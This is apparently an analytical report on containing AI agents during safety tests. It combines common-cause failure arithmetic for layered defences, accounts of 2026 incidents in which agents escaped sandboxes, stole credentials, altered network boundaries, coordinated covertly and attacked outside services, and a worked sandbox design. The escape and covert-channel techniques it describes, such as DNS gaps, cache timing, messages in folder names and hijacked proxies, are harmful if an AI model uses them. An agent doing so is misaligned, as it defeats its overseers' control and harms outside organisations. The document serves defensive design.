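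Outside defences still limit harm, so a serious estimate of risk has to include the defences an agent is likely to meet. Mythos 5's package would have reached more than 15 systems if PyPI had left it online for a week. An evaluator who assumed that every attack on an outsider succeeds would overestimate the harm from most tests and miss differences between them. A test is less dangerous if the agent can reach only well-defended services than if it can reach neglected hospital equipment.

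The two positions conflict only if one number has to do two jobs. Let *p* be the probability that an agent attacks an outside organisation during a test, and *q* the probability that the organisation's defences fail to stop it. The probability of a successful attack is then:

p × q

An example with invented figures shows the general problem. Suppose the evaluator puts *p* at 2% and *q* at 10%, and has a rule against any test with more than a 0.5% chance of harming an outsider. The product is 0.2%, so the test appears to comply. Counting only the evaluator's own controls, the risk is 2%, four times the limit. The test passes only because the evaluator expects outsiders to stop nine out of ten attacks at their own expense.

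The 0.2% may be a good estimate of harm, and the evaluator should use it to decide how large a response team to keep ready and whom to warn first. When deciding whether to run the test, however, it should set *q* to 1, as though every outsider were defenceless, and reduce *p* with its own controls. Even if outsiders' defences would probably prevent harm, that doesn't justify running the test with weak controls.

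Someone who runs safety tests could object that outsiders benefit from them, because if nobody finds out what a model can do before its release, criminals may later use it against the same companies and agencies. This is a good reason to accept that *p* will never be zero, and AISI, as a public body, is better placed to make that argument than a company preparing a product. But the argument only justifies accepting some risk. The evaluator still doesn't control an outsider's login page and shouldn't describe it as one of its own safeguards.

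An outsider's restrictions can become a proper layer if the outsider agrees to take part. For example, a code-hosting platform could give an evaluator test accounts, agree limits on what the accounts may do, let the evaluator test those limits beforehand, and name a contact. The evaluator would then know something about *q* for that platform, and the platform would have been able to refuse.

AISI's own changes mostly affect *p*. It is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test. Staff must now justify internet access each time, whereas it used to be standard in this kind of test. AISI also wants evaluators to limit in advance how far a model could act outside its remit, because containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within bounds. Containment should not depend on outsiders' vigilance either.

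Outsiders have good reason to protect themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, advised organisations with online services on 11 August to consider that AI agents might find and exploit weaknesses quickly and at scale. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, similarly suggested at the parliamentary hearing covered by Information Age that Australian organisations invest more in website safeguards. He was right that people with bad intentions could use agents in the same way. But an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal, so following his advice would also mean that victims pay for part of the remedy.

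### Disclosure and liability

Many victims will not learn of an attack unless the agent's operator tells them. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. He said OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it is better to warn people before it has all of them. The company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents.

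Nolan reports that no US legislation requires OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious ones within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the German wiki, but would not say when. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome this. Even when a company reports an incident to a regulator, however, outside defenders such as a wiki's moderators may still not learn who is filling their pages.

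Liability is less settled. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate basis for a legal claim, and notes that GitHub reportedly confirmed such a breach in the AISI case. That gives the platform a claim, but it is less obviously useful to a maintainer who had to deal with many fake personas.

The Australian government is also examining whether the Medicare breach broke the law. Whether someone has broken a computer misuse law generally depends on what they knew or intended. The basic offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. That knowledge is hard to attribute to staff who thought their test had no internet connection. It might be easier to attribute to an evaluator whose written plan relied on strangers' logins to stop the agent, since the plan would show that its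 staff had expected the agent to try them.

Members of the US Congress have directed their criticism at the operator, OpenAI. On 2 September Representative Casar (2026) wrote to the company that its earlier answers revealed "improper sandboxing" and flawed security practices, both its own and those of the outside software it relied on. Casar also complained that OpenAI had not released its logs. A week later Senator Blumenthal (2026) expressed alarm that the company's agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate with one another.

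## When several layers are better than one: independence, shared causes and repeated attempts

An evaluator that cannot count on outsiders' defences has to rely on its own layers, so it needs to know how much protection each one adds. Suppose an agent must get past two layers to cause harm, and each layer has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both layers fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The failures are independent only if the failure of one layer does not change the chance that the other fails.

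Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, gives the rule that also covers layers that are not independent:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

An agent that takes over the first layer may find a password there for the second. The last term is then close to 1, and two layers protect little better than one. Dependence can also help the defender. In Rausand's example, two machines disturb each other with heat or vibration, so when one breaks down, the other is less likely to fail. An alarm on the first layer can have a similar effect if staff respond by closing the route through the second.

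The probabilities for agents in the examples below are invented. They illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real sandbox.

### What a shared cause does to the sum

Nuclear engineers had the same problem with backup equipment, which sometimes failed together with the equipment it was backing up. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models in the Quantification of Common Cause Failures* (2023), trace the standard way of calculating this, the beta-factor model, to 1974. The model splits each layer's failures into those that affect only that layer and those with a common cause that brings down every layer. Let *p* be the probability that a layer fails and *b* the share of its failures that have a common cause. Both layers fail if the common cause occurs, or if each fails separately:

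P(both fail) = bp + ((1 − b)p)²

Suppose each of two layers has a probability *p* = 0.1 of failing, and a fraction *b* = 0.2 of each layer's failures come from a common cause that makes both fail. The common cause then contributes 0.02 to the probability that both layers fail. Each layer also has a 0.08 chance of failing separately, so the chance that both do is 0.08 squared, or 0.0064. The total is 0.0264, more than two and a half times the 0.01 that independence would give, and the common cause accounts for about three quarters of it.

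Further layers, if they share the same common cause, hardly help:

| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0264 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0205 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0200 |

The right-hand column can never fall below 0.02, the probability of the common cause. Jones (2025) makes this point about backup systems of every kind in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference presentation. Harden (2017) worked through an example with spacecraft communication lines in *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy*. He assumed that each line fails once in 1,000 times and took the share of common-cause failures from nuclear industry data. Two lines then fail together about once in 14,300 times, whereas two independent lines would do so once in a million. Even eight lines, which all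 fail together once in 233,200 times, are less reliable than two independent ones would be.

According to Jones, a tenth of failures typically have a common cause. Rausand describes a checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 that produces values of *b* between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the type of equipment. Its questions, about 40 in all, cover matters such as physical separation and staff training. These figures come from machinery breakdowns, so they may not apply to a sandbox and a firewall when an agent is actively looking for a weakness in both.

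The model also assumes that a common cause disables every layer or none, while a real one might disable two layers out of four. Govardhan Rao and colleagues found 20 variants of the model, and report that the original suits systems with two channels but predicts too many failures for systems with more. Rausand adds that the model holds *p* fixed, so any reduction in common causes appears as an increase in separate failures. If a designer halves the common causes in the example above, the true chance of a double failure falls to 0.0164, but entering *b* = 0.1 without changing *p* gives 0.0181.

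### How separate layers come to share a cause

Rausand divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why one item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. He advises engineers to find coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same software, staff, procedures or location. Such similarities might be found in several places in an agent environment.

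If two services accept the same credential, an agent that steals it can get past both, even if each service checks it properly. The proxy credential that OpenAI's workloads shared had a related effect, since any agent in any of those workloads could use it as a starting point.

Two layers may also have the same administrator. If one cloud account can change both the sandbox settings and the firewall, whoever controls that account can switch off both. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's research network obtained tokens, including some for the company's cloud identity service. They used their new access to change the network boundary, creating public entry points from the internet that may have exposed some internal systems. A shared administrator is a risk even without an attacker, because a person who misunderstands one firewall rule will probably misunderstand it everywhere. OpenAI notes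 that gaps often come from human error, or from several unrelated changes that are harmless individually.

Two controls may depend on the same software product. GitLab traces the failure of both the limit on reach and the limit on authority in OpenAI's environment to the package proxy, although a diagram might show them as separate controls. Replacing a product with a fresh copy, as OpenAI did on 6 July, removes an intruder but leaves any undiscovered flaw in place.

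One layer may store the secret that opens the next, as happened with Hugging Face's VPN key. Some reliability engineers would call this a cascading failure and reserve "common cause" for failures that do not lead to one another. The distinction matters for the repair, because moving the key stops the first failure from leading to the second without any change to either layer. It matters less when calculating the chance that both layers fail, because with either kind of failure the second layer is much more likely to fail once the first has.

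Finally, an allowed service may have wider access than the sandbox, as the package proxy did. An agent that takes over such a service bypasses both the sandbox boundary and the outbound network block at once.

### Different programs, the same mistakes

A designer can guard against an unknown flaw in one product by building the second layer from a different product. Jones recommends this for machinery, and also recommends using different manufacturers. But backup hardware works well largely because parts wear out at different times, and software does not wear out. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the benefit for software depends on whether design faults in separate programs make them fail at different times.

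Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Multi-version programming, also called N-version programming, means running several programs written from the same specification and accepting the majority's answer. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

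Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Given how often each program failed, if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

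About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds numbers. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. The shared faults did not come from a mistake in the specification, and those in the early analysis all involved programs from both universities. Inexperience does not explain them either, because the most experienced real-time programmer's version had several faults in common with others.

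Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. The original paper concluded that several versions may be less reliable together than they would be if they failed independently, but it did not call the method useless.

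The experiment applies most directly to layers that do the same job, such as two outbound filters from different suppliers. A virtual machine and a token check solve different problems, so their programmers have fewer chances to make the same mistake. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so easy to write that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification. This adds a newer reason for caution, because if the same model writes both filters, its habits are a coupling factor, and we cannot estimate the strength of that factor from an experiment on human programmers.

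### Holes that an agent looks for

Many safety professionals picture layered defence using James Reason's Swiss-cheese model. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness, and an accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard through. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that some holes are latent failures, such as a poor management decision or a flawed design, and others are active failures by frontline staff. The July incident involved both a latent failure, the proxy's open route to the internet, and an active one, the advice on 27 June that there was no need to stop the test.

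The model is weaker at explaining how a failure passes from one slice to the next. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes holes that "open and close at random" and notes that the model emphasises randomness over deliberate action. This makes sense for hospital accidents, which nobody is trying to cause, but an agent that wants to reach the internet searches for holes. It can try one slice until it finds a hole, then do the same with the next, so the holes never have to line up. It may also be able to make a new hole, or keep one open until it needs it.

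Perneger surveyed 85 people who said they knew the Swiss cheese model well. When asked how to make health care safer, 76 chose plugging a hole and 27 chose adding a slice. Perneger counted both answers as correct. Plugging a hole is a sensible preference when the holes in different slices share a cause, since a new slice with the same hole adds very little protection.

### Many attempts at one layer

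If an agent can keep trying, a layer's chance of stopping one attempt is a poor guide to how long it will hold. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt gets through and *n* the number of attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With *q* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is about 63%. A layer that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts will probably fail at least once if an agent makes 1,000. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board had made one such attempt, the chance would have been about 70%.

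Some of those agents were working on tasks that no model had ever solved, which gave them a reason to keep trying. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among ExploitGym's 898. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent stops once it solves its task, but if the task is impossible, it can keep probing until its budget runs out. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the message board.

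The formula assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, which is doubtful when the attempts come from copies of one model. On 9 July, two agents running the same model separately gained control of the machines beneath their sandboxes. Copies of a model can probably find the same flaws, and they may also have the same limits.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a layer has a flaw the model can find, and that each attempt on a flawed layer succeeds 1% of the time. The average chance of success per attempt is then 0.1%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 63%, but here it is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the layer has no such flaw. Dependence between attempts can therefore help the defender, unlike dependence between layers, which hurts. After the first success, however, the defender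 knows that the flaw exists and should expect each new attempt to succeed 1% of the time, ten times the original estimate.

### Progress that agents keep

Suppose there are two layers and an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each. If every attempt has to start from outside and pass both, the chance of success is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so the agent needs 10,000 attempts on average to succeed. In those attempts it gets past the first layer about 100 times, but about 99 of those times it fails at the second and loses its progress.

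If the agent can stay past the first layer after failing at the second, it needs on average 100 attempts to pass the first and another 100 to pass the second, or 200 in total instead of 10,000. Several agents can share those attempts if they leave each other logins and notes, as they did on the message board.

The gap widens with more layers. Three layers take a million attempts if the agent must pass all of them in a single attempt, and 300 if it keeps its progress. In general, *k* layers take (1/q)ᵏ attempts without saved progress and k/q with it. A defender who expects a new layer to multiply the agent's work by 100 will overestimate its benefit against agents that save their progress, because the layer adds only 100 attempts for them.

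### Whether agents must beat every control at once

OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls for each security goal because a group of agents then "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls." In the example with 200 attempts, the two layers are fully independent, since the agent's chance of passing the second is 1% no matter how it passed the first. However, the agent doesn't have to pass both at once, so independence alone does not produce the benefit OpenAI describes.

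The claim is right in the narrower sense that every control on an agent's route must be open to it at the moment it causes harm. But the agent can open them one at a time over several days, as OpenAI's agents did in July, if the earlier ones stay open. OpenAI itself warns in its discussion of the threat that agents can "share discoveries, build on one another's progress", which is hard to reconcile with the word "simultaneously".

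OpenAI's advice to use independent controls is still good, partly because it covers detection as well as prevention. Each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice, and an alarm can make it much harder to save progress. Let *d* be the chance that a failed attempt sets off an alarm that ends the whole campaign. The agent gets past both layers before that happens with probability:

(q / (q + (1 − q)d))²

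Without an alarm, an agent with unlimited attempts is certain to succeed eventually. If each attempt on a layer has a 1% chance of success (*q* = 0.01) and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of detection, the agent's chance of getting through two layers falls to about 25%. With a 10% chance of detection, it falls to less than 1%. Each further layer multiplies the agent's chance by the same fraction, even though the agent keeps its progress between attempts.

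An alarm counts in this formula only if somebody acts on it. For OpenAI's alert of 27 June, *d* was effectively zero.

### What brings the larger figure back

A defender can also make the layers' probabilities multiply again by undoing the agents' progress. How well this works depends on how often the defender does it. The next table uses the same two layers, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and counts each try at either layer as one attempt.

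| When the agent loses its progress | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|
| After every failure | About 10,000 |
| After every 10 attempts | About 2,340 |
| After every 100 attempts | About 340 |
| Never | 200 |

An agent needs about 100 attempts to pass one layer, so a reset every 100 attempts comes too late to help much. A nightly rebuild might be frequent enough against a human intruder who tries a few things a day but of little use against hundreds of agents working in parallel. Defenders should therefore measure the time between resets in attempts rather than days.

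The resets in the table also remove everything, which is hard in practice because agents can save their progress in several forms, each needing its own remedy. Rebuilding a system from a clean copy removes hidden accounts and programs. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI did this for the machines it knew the agents had taken over, but this approach misses any that investigators have not found.

Changing credentials makes stolen copies useless, as long as the keys that sign new credentials are changed too. OpenAI notes that agents with the proxy's signing key did not need to keep a hidden program running on the proxy, so a search for one could have found nothing while the agents still had a way back in.

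Defenders also need to clear shared storage. The agents that reused the stolen key material on 19 July also found token-forging code left over from an earlier test. A new run can build on earlier agents' work if it can still reach their files, even when it uses a new model.

A method for getting past a layer is harder to take away from an agent than a file. If a rebuilt system has the same flaw, an agent with a note on how to exploit it can pass that layer again on the first try. The rebuild barely slows the agents down unless someone fixes the flaw as well as deleting the note.

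Training can also carry progress from one attempt to the next. The internal research model behind much of the July attack had been trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the proxy. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded improvised communication between agents, and that this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model during the test. Rebuilding the proxy does not change what the model has learned. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and of models derived from it.

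### What it would take to measure joint failure

No known published study measures how often two layers around an agent fail together. The incident reports describe the attempts that succeeded and some that did not, but calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of attempts at each layer. Anthropic's review covers 141,006 test runs, but it counts the runs that ended in unauthorised access, not how each control performed. SandboxEscapeBench measures only escapes from a container.

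To measure whether two layers depend on each other, an evaluator would have to test the second layer under two conditions. In some runs, agents would attack the first layer and continue if they got through. In others, they would start just beyond the first layer, without any secrets or access they would have gained by taking it over. If agents beat the second layer more often after breaking through the first than after starting beyond it, that would be evidence of dependence. However, the agents that break through may also be more capable, so the evaluator would need to compare agents of similar skill.

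The evaluator would also have to run one series in which everything is wiped between attempts and another in which agents can leave things for each other. Comparing the two would show how much saved progress helps the agents. The evaluator would also need to set a limit on how far apart two failures can occur and still count as joint, and this limit should not be short. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a damp room, which may fail a long time apart even though the damp causes every failure. A stolen key that an agent uses six days later is a similar case.

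The rarer joint failure is, the more runs an evaluator needs. The number is manageable at the rates in the first example, where 1,000 runs would produce about 26 double failures with the common cause and about 10 without it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 runs with no double failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software, no experiment can justify the assumption that separate programs fail independently.

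The results of even a large experiment would apply only to the agents tested. A model that finds flaws more easily than its predecessor raises *q* at every layer, possibly on the day it arrives. For a defender relying on measurements from last year's model, the new model is a common cause of failure across the layers.

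## How to design a sandboxed environment that expects its boundary to fail

A defender who cannot measure how often layers fail together can still assume that each one has failed and work out what an agent could do next. The answer does not depend on the agent's skill, so it still applies to a stronger model, provided the defender has found every route the agent could take.

Suppose a company wants to measure how well a model repairs old Python programs. The test has 300 tasks, each with its own run. The agent receives a broken program in a sandbox, installs the libraries it needs, and hands in a repaired version. A separate grader program then checks the repair with hidden tests. In the team's first draft, each sandbox is a container that can contact four services: a package proxy, a DNS resolver that looks up network addresses, a log collector, and a store for results. All 300 runs share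 one proxy credential.

### Map what each service can contact

The team traces what each of the four services can contact, then what those systems can contact, until every route either ends inside the company or reaches the internet. GitLab advises treating any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it were exposed to the public internet, because anyone who takes over the workload can attack that service.

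The team needs to know what a caller can do at each allowed address, not just which addresses are allowed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that an outsider found in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. The agent needed to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its allowlist. A planted file could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as granting everything a caller can do at that address.

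Routine services belong on the map too. After July, OpenAI kept a few connections from its research environment for metrics, logging and authentication, then had its own agents attack them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found flaws that gave limited internet access in "almost every one of these services".

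### Assume that an agent has taken over each component

Next, the team writes down what an agent would gain by fully controlling each component on the map. They include the host machine, because an agent that broke out of its container would end up there.

| Component | What it can contact | What an agent gains by taking it over | Change to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | The whole internet and the company's private code store | An internet connection, the shared credential, private code, and control of what every other run installs | Replace it with a read-only copy of chosen packages |
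| DNS resolver | Name servers anywhere on the internet | A narrow channel for messages to the outside | Let it answer only for the internal names that a run needs |
| Log collector | An outside monitoring company | That company's key, and the power to alter records of every run | Let it only add entries, and have a separate system fetch them |
| Results store | The grader | Other runs' answers, and a way to send harmful files to the grader | Give each run a folder it can only add to, and put the grader in its own sandbox |
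| Host machine | The internal network and the cloud provider's management service | Every sandbox on the machine, and the machine's rights in the cloud account | Use a virtual machine for each run, and remove the host's cloud rights |

The proxy comes first because taking it over gives an agent both a way out and new authority. The grader opens files that the agent wrote, much as Hugging Face's worker opened a dataset that an agent had uploaded, but it is easy to miss because the agent never contacts it directly.

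The team can quickly check the result against guidance from AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and the SANS Institute (a security training organisation). As Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises it, no single agent should have all three of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The repair agent has to read untrusted programs and packages, so the team removes the private code and the internet connection.

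Anthropic's developer documentation rates the performance overhead of virtual machines as high and that of ordinary containers as low. The extra overhead is probably acceptable for 300 short runs of a model that might attack its surroundings. An organisation that runs millions of jobs, most of them harmless, could reasonably keep those in containers and reserve virtual machines for the risky ones.

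### Give each run its own identity

In the new design, each run receives a token when its virtual machine starts. The token lets the run download packages and add files to its own results folder, and it expires a few minutes after the run's four-hour time limit. The services accept it only from that virtual machine. If the team sees run 57 using run 112's token, it knows which two runs to examine and can cancel both tokens without stopping the other 298 runs.

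The key that signs these tokens stays on a system that the sandboxes and their hosts cannot contact, unlike the key that OpenAI's agents took from the package proxy.

Published designs differ on whether the agent should hold any credentials. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay on the host and the virtual machine gets a limited token for the session. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes a stricter arrangement, in which a proxy outside the agent's process adds credentials to its requests. CrowdStrike, a security company that advised OpenAI after the July incident, also keeps live secrets out of its test environments and uses only test credentials or decoys. NVIDIA also recommends adding secrets from outside.

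When only the proxy holds the key, the agent cannot copy the key but can still ask the proxy to use it. A narrow scope is therefore just as important as when the agent holds the key itself.

### Put network limits in two places

OpenAI now requires risky model code to run inside virtual machines with two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and another in the cluster-wide infrastructure. It has also added controls meant to stop a workload, or a service an agent has taken over, from changing its own network boundary, as agents did on 19 July.

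The repair test splits control of its network restrictions between two teams. The platform team sets a filter on each host that allows connections only to the package copy, the resolver, the log collector and the results store. The network team, working from a separate cloud account, places the hosts in a part of the network with no route to the internet. Neither team's accounts can change the other's settings.

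Both limits have to cover DNS as well as ordinary connections. OpenAI announced improvements to its sandboxes on 18 August, and on 20 September an agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in DNS filtering. OpenAI admitted to "a gap in our controls over network restrictions" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). NVIDIA recommends limiting DNS to designated, trusted resolvers, but a trusted resolver that forwards questions to the internet can still carry messages out. The resolver in the repair test therefore answers only for a few internal names and forwards nothing.

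### Shrink or replace supporting services

GitLab recommends that operators treat the package proxy as if it faced the internet. It also recommends that they block all requests that a machine installing software never makes, such as administrative or token-renewal requests, allow the proxy to contact only the registries it serves, and watch for traffic unlike ordinary downloads, including connections that stay open and large amounts of outgoing data.

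These measures suit an organisation that has to keep its proxy, but they leave gaps. OpenAI's similar restrictions on its rebuilt proxy held for less than two days. Limiting the proxy to known registries also leaves a way out, because registries accept uploads. An agent that controlled a proxy connected to PyPI could publish a package there, as Mythos 5 did.

OpenAI went further and removed the proxy from its research environment. The repair team does the same. Before the test, the team runs a known correct repair of every task and records which packages each repair installs. It then copies those packages, along with some popular alternatives, to a plain file server with no internet connection. Each host keeps a list of fingerprints, short codes computed from the contents of each package, and refuses any file that does not match. An agent that took over the file server could not use it to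 reach the internet or pass altered packages to other runs.

The server should be as simple as possible. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software was dependable in its products, while the part that failed was a proxy it had written itself. But established software can also fail. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents OpenAI set to test its new defences broke out of virtual machines.

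The same replacement can work for web access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, introduces an "offline world", a large collection of stored web pages that models can search without accessing live sites. OpenAI had resumed training with it on 1 October. Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

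### What isolation costs

OpenAI reports that stricter environments have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler doubted that physically separating data centres from the internet would be worth the burden, since research teams would have to work inside them. His objection applies less to OpenAI's stored web, which cuts off the models from the live internet but lets researchers stay where they are, although someone has to build the collection and keep it current.

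The repair test can understate a model's skill, because the model may need a library that nobody copied or fail at a repair that a newer version of a library would have made easy. The team can count the packages that agents requested but did not get, to estimate how large this error might be and decide what to add next time.

Isolation can also make an agent more useful. When Anthropic put its coding agent in a sandbox that blocked network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent could do most of its work without asking.

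### Clear whatever one run can leave for another

Because saved progress helps agents so much, each repair run starts in a fresh virtual machine, which the host destroys afterwards. NVIDIA similarly recommends managing a sandbox's lifecycle so that code and secrets do not accumulate in it.

It is hard to find everything that counts as writable. After OpenAI rebuilt its package proxy, agents could no longer leave messages in files, so they wrote them in folder names. In training, agents had put messages into web addresses that a shared index page then stored. The team should look for anything that one run can change and another can observe, including error pages, download counts and lists of recent requests.

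Even separate virtual machines may share hardware. Engadget reports that OpenAI's test agents communicated through a processor's cache, a small, fast memory, by timing how long data took to load. The repair team could prevent this by giving each run its own physical machine. It might accept the risk of such a slow channel when testing program repair, but the extra machines would be easier to justify when testing attack skills.

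Clearing state can also destroy evidence. Before the host deletes a virtual machine, it should copy the machine's disk and records to storage that no later run can read.

### Keep irreversible actions for people

The repaired programs may be useful to the volunteers who maintain the originals, but the agents cannot send them. If the company wants to offer a repair, an employee reviews it after the test and submits it from another system. The same applies to deleting results and expanding a run's permissions.

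Human approval works only if requests are rare. If 300 runs each install 20 packages and every package needs approval, reviewers face 6,000 requests. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. With the package copy in place, runs can install anything in it without approval, so people review only additions to the copy.

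CrowdStrike pauses an agent that tries to install system packages or relax a security setting, and refuses the action if no operator answers in time. The operator can approve the action once or for the rest of the run. NVIDIA rejects the second option and wants a new decision each time an action would break the sandbox's isolation. It also wants changes to an agent's own configuration files blocked with no option to approve them, whereas CrowdStrike lets an operator allow changes to its equivalent settings. NVIDIA's rule is safer for those files because some can start programs outside the sandbox. For routine actions, asking every time may only teach people to approve requests automatically.

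Approval also has to come through a channel that agents cannot write to. During the July attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation.

### Let an agent report that it is blocked

Every restriction described so far can make a task impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board were among those 198. Some agents used riskier methods the longer they worked.

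An agent needs a permitted way to report that it cannot continue. In the repair test, the agent has a tool that takes a short explanation, such as the name of a missing package, and ends the run. CrowdStrike's system helps in a smaller way by telling the agent why it refused an action, so the agent can look for an allowed alternative.

The tool for reporting being blocked will not be much use if agents are penalized for using it. Suppose a solved task scores 1, a failed task scores 0, and a report of being blocked scores *b*. An agent that maximizes only its expected score will report when its chance of success is below *b*. If *b* is zero, it never gains by reporting. If *b* is 0.05, it gives up on tasks that it estimates it has less than a 5% chance of solving.

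But "success" here includes cheating, so an agent that estimates a 20% chance of stealing the answer will still prefer to try. The exit therefore works only alongside a strong boundary and a grader that gives no credit for stolen answers. Setting *b* too high leads agents to abandon hard tasks they could have solved. During a test, a model may also follow habits it learned in training, regardless of how the test is scored.

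*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI is similarly expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also describes agents that were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right answer, because they wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had found it. Clearly stating what counted as finished might have removed that reason to continue.

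Some agents that read the message board refused to join the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. A reporting tool could let such an agent send a warning.

The repair team can check most reports of being blocked, because it ran a correct repair of every task under the same restrictions before the test. If that repair succeeded, the agent was probably held back by its own limits. When a task has no known solution, as with some ExploitGym tasks, a team can't make this check and has to investigate repeated reports by hand.

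### Treat the model's good behaviour as one more layer

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure it was not supposed to touch. OpenAI reported from its own preliminary experiments that the harness and system prompt used in its products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold compared with the lighter prompts used in research. It does not give the underlying rates, and it attributes the drop to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

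A hundredfold reduction would be very valuable, but it may not be enough against many agents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so the same reduction would have left about seven. Even that might have been too many, because a single agent found the 14 user tokens that the others then used. The number could have been lower than seven, since agents on the message board influenced one another, or higher, since the ratio comes from a different setting.

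Anthropic reports comparable limits for its own measures. An automatic reviewer in its coding agent catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. In an internal exercise, a colleague tricked an employee into giving the agent a harmful prompt, and the agent sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The prompt reached the model as a request from the user. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have prevented the leak, through egress control and limits on which files the agent could read.

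The SANS and AWS guidance is the strictest. It states that "the model is never the control" and lists default refusal of every tool call that no rule permits as the most important safeguard. CrowdStrike also puts its rules in the agent's prompt, but only so that the agent doesn't waste time on actions the software will refuse. OpenAI gives the model's behaviour more weight as a system matures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's behaviour, and more on alignment and system-level controls once people use the model for practical work.

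The repair team can include both the prompt and the automatic reviewer, because neither should stop a model from repairing a program. But it counts them as one layer, since both depend on how language models behave and a new model could weaken them together. When the team works out what an agent could do after taking over the host, it assumes this layer has already failed.

### Decide who can stop a run, and how fast

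OpenAI now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default was different on 27 June, when on-call staff correctly linked a run to the scan but saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also plans clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

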